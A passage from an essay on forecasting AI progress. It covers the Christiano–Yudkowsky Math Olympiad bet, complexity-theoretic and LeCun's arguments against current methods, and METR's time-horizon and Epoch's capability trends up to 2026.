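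Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term question on which their forecasts differed, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at under 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16 percent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

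Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the two were not far apart, and both men had thought the result unlikely. If Yudkowsky's figure was exactly 16 percent and Christiano's exactly 8, then by Bayes' rule the result doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. An observer who began at 50 percent should now give that view 67 percent. If the AI systems had failed, the same observer should have given Christiano's view only 52 percent.

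The question was also a poor test of whether progress is smooth. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. Fast but smooth progress would explain the rise from 28 points to 35 at least as well as a sudden jump would. Neither AI system solved the hardest problem in 2025. Christiano had put the chance that an AI would solve it at under 4 percent.

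### Arguments that current methods cannot succeed

The impossibility argument that looks strongest comes from the theory of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did. She must use them to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than chance.

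Van Rooij and colleagues then consider the problem of telling data that some small program fits perfectly from data on which no small program does better than chance. A method that always solved the engineer's task efficiently could also solve this problem, since it would succeed on the first kind of data and fail on the second. But the problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists think no efficient method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. They conclude that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data in any practical amount of time.

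The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn every possible pattern of situations and responses, but human behaviour is one particular pattern and may be much easier to learn than the hardest one. He argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the fact that each learning method learns some patterns more easily than others.

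Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training even a network of three artificial neurons is NP-complete, and so as hard in the worst case as the problem van Rooij and colleagues use. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters, because the data they care about are not the worst case. The intractability theorem may be correct, but like Newcomb's scaling law, it rules out the machine only with a further premise, which is doubtful here.

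Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a narrower claim. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, an article in Alliancy from September 2026, quotes him calling large language models (LLMs) "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn to predict how the physical world changes. His argument depends on the premise that a model trained mainly to predict text can't learn enough about the world from that training.

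In talks from 2023 he also gave a mathematical argument. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each word, the chance that an answer of n words is still right is

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per word, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of being right. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't go back and correct them. It sets no fixed limit on length unless the error rate has a minimum, since halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of answer a model can give with the same chance of being right.

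Like Viswanathan's claim about lithium-ion batteries, LeCun's concerns one method and leaves open whether another would work. But it is harder to test because the method keeps changing. Developers now also train language models on images, reward them for solving problems and connect them to other software. If such a system reached human level, people could argue about whether it was still an LLM.

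### How long a task can AI complete?

The most closely watched trend in AI is in the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They gave the same tasks to AI models and fitted a curve to each model's success rate against the time people had needed. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes 50 percent. A horizon of one hour means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

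| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 percent. If models failed at a constant rate per minute of work, as LeCun's formula implies, the rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours would mean this rate had fallen by a factor of more than 270. So the error rate in his argument has been far from constant over time.

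Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, though for the horizon at 80 percent success.

METR can no longer measure the best models well. It warned on its tracker in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. These data therefore can't show whether the time horizon has kept doubling since the spring of 2026.

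Forecasts based on this trend have done well so far, though they have tended to predict slower progress than occurred. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for eight hours by the middle of 2026, according to jessicata's collection of AI predictions on the forum LessWrong. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February, if a 50 percent success rate is enough. Ryan Greenblatt expected the horizon to double every 170 days and reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. On that path it would have reached 16 hours in about December 2026, but it did so at least eight months earlier.

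By contrast, jessicata found that most of the predictions she checked about 2025 had overestimated AI. Elon Musk, for example, had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. She warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

### A steady trend or a new idea?

Epoch AI found a similar change with a different measure, its capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. The rate has since held steady, with the best score rising from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

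The most likely cause is a new training method. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Other developers soon copied the approach, and much of the improvement since then has been in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But the timing doesn't prove that the method was the cause, since companies were also spending much more on computing.

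The effect on the slope of the trend was large, but the jump was small. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-4, it would have been about two hours in March 2026. The measured horizon was at least eight times as long, which is at least three doublings, or 21 months, ahead of the trend. Extending Epoch AI's index at its rate before April 2024 puts GPT-6 Astra about 20 months ahead of the old trend. Grace counted jumps in technological trends only when they were worth at least ten years of progress, and neither measure shows a jump close to that size.

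The old trend therefore underestimated the rate, but not badly. A forecaster who updated the slope each year would have stayed fairly close, while one who kept to the long-run average would have fallen further behind every month. Alexander similarly calls the 2024 change interesting but well short of the paradigm shift he understood Yudkowsky to be predicting.

Nobody knows how long the faster rate will last. It may partly reflect companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low starting point, which they can't do indefinitely. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) calculates that if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 170 days, AI will complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in four years, but it expresses little confidence in extrapolating that far. Growth in computing power will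 probably slow towards the end of that period, while AI could accelerate progress by speeding up AI research.

### Which level would count?

Nobody seriously disputes that models do much better on these tests than they did in 2023, but people disagree about what level of performance would amount to human-level or transformative AI. MIRI wrote in 2013 that a useful forecast needed a measure that improves predictably and has a level that robustly implies strong AI, and that nobody had found such a measure. Time horizons have improved fairly predictably, but nobody has shown that any particular horizon implies strong AI.

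The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, originally used METR's time horizons to predict when an "Automated Coder" would arrive. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to Alexander, the group guessed that AI would seriously begin to speed up its own development once its time horizon was between a few weeks and a few months.

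If this is the right scale, the exact threshold matters fairly little, because the horizon grows so fast. If it starts at 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches a working month (167 hours) in the spring of 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches them in the spring of 2028 and the spring of 2030.

The required reliability matters about as much. If a model fails at a constant rate per minute of work, its horizon at 99 percent success is about a seventieth of its horizon at 50 percent. A model with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent would then be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. Reaching 16 hours at 99 percent would take another six doublings, or two years at four months each. The real gap may be wider, because Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were about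 a fifth as long as those at 50 percent, while a constant failure rate would make them about a third as long.

The larger uncertainty is whether reaching any level on this scale would be enough. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with clear goals that a computer can score automatically. A job may also depend on judging what is worth doing, dealing with people or handling objects. If LeCun is right that human-level intelligence needs an understanding of the physical world that language models can't acquire, the horizon could reach a year and it would still be unclear when anyone will build a system with that understanding.
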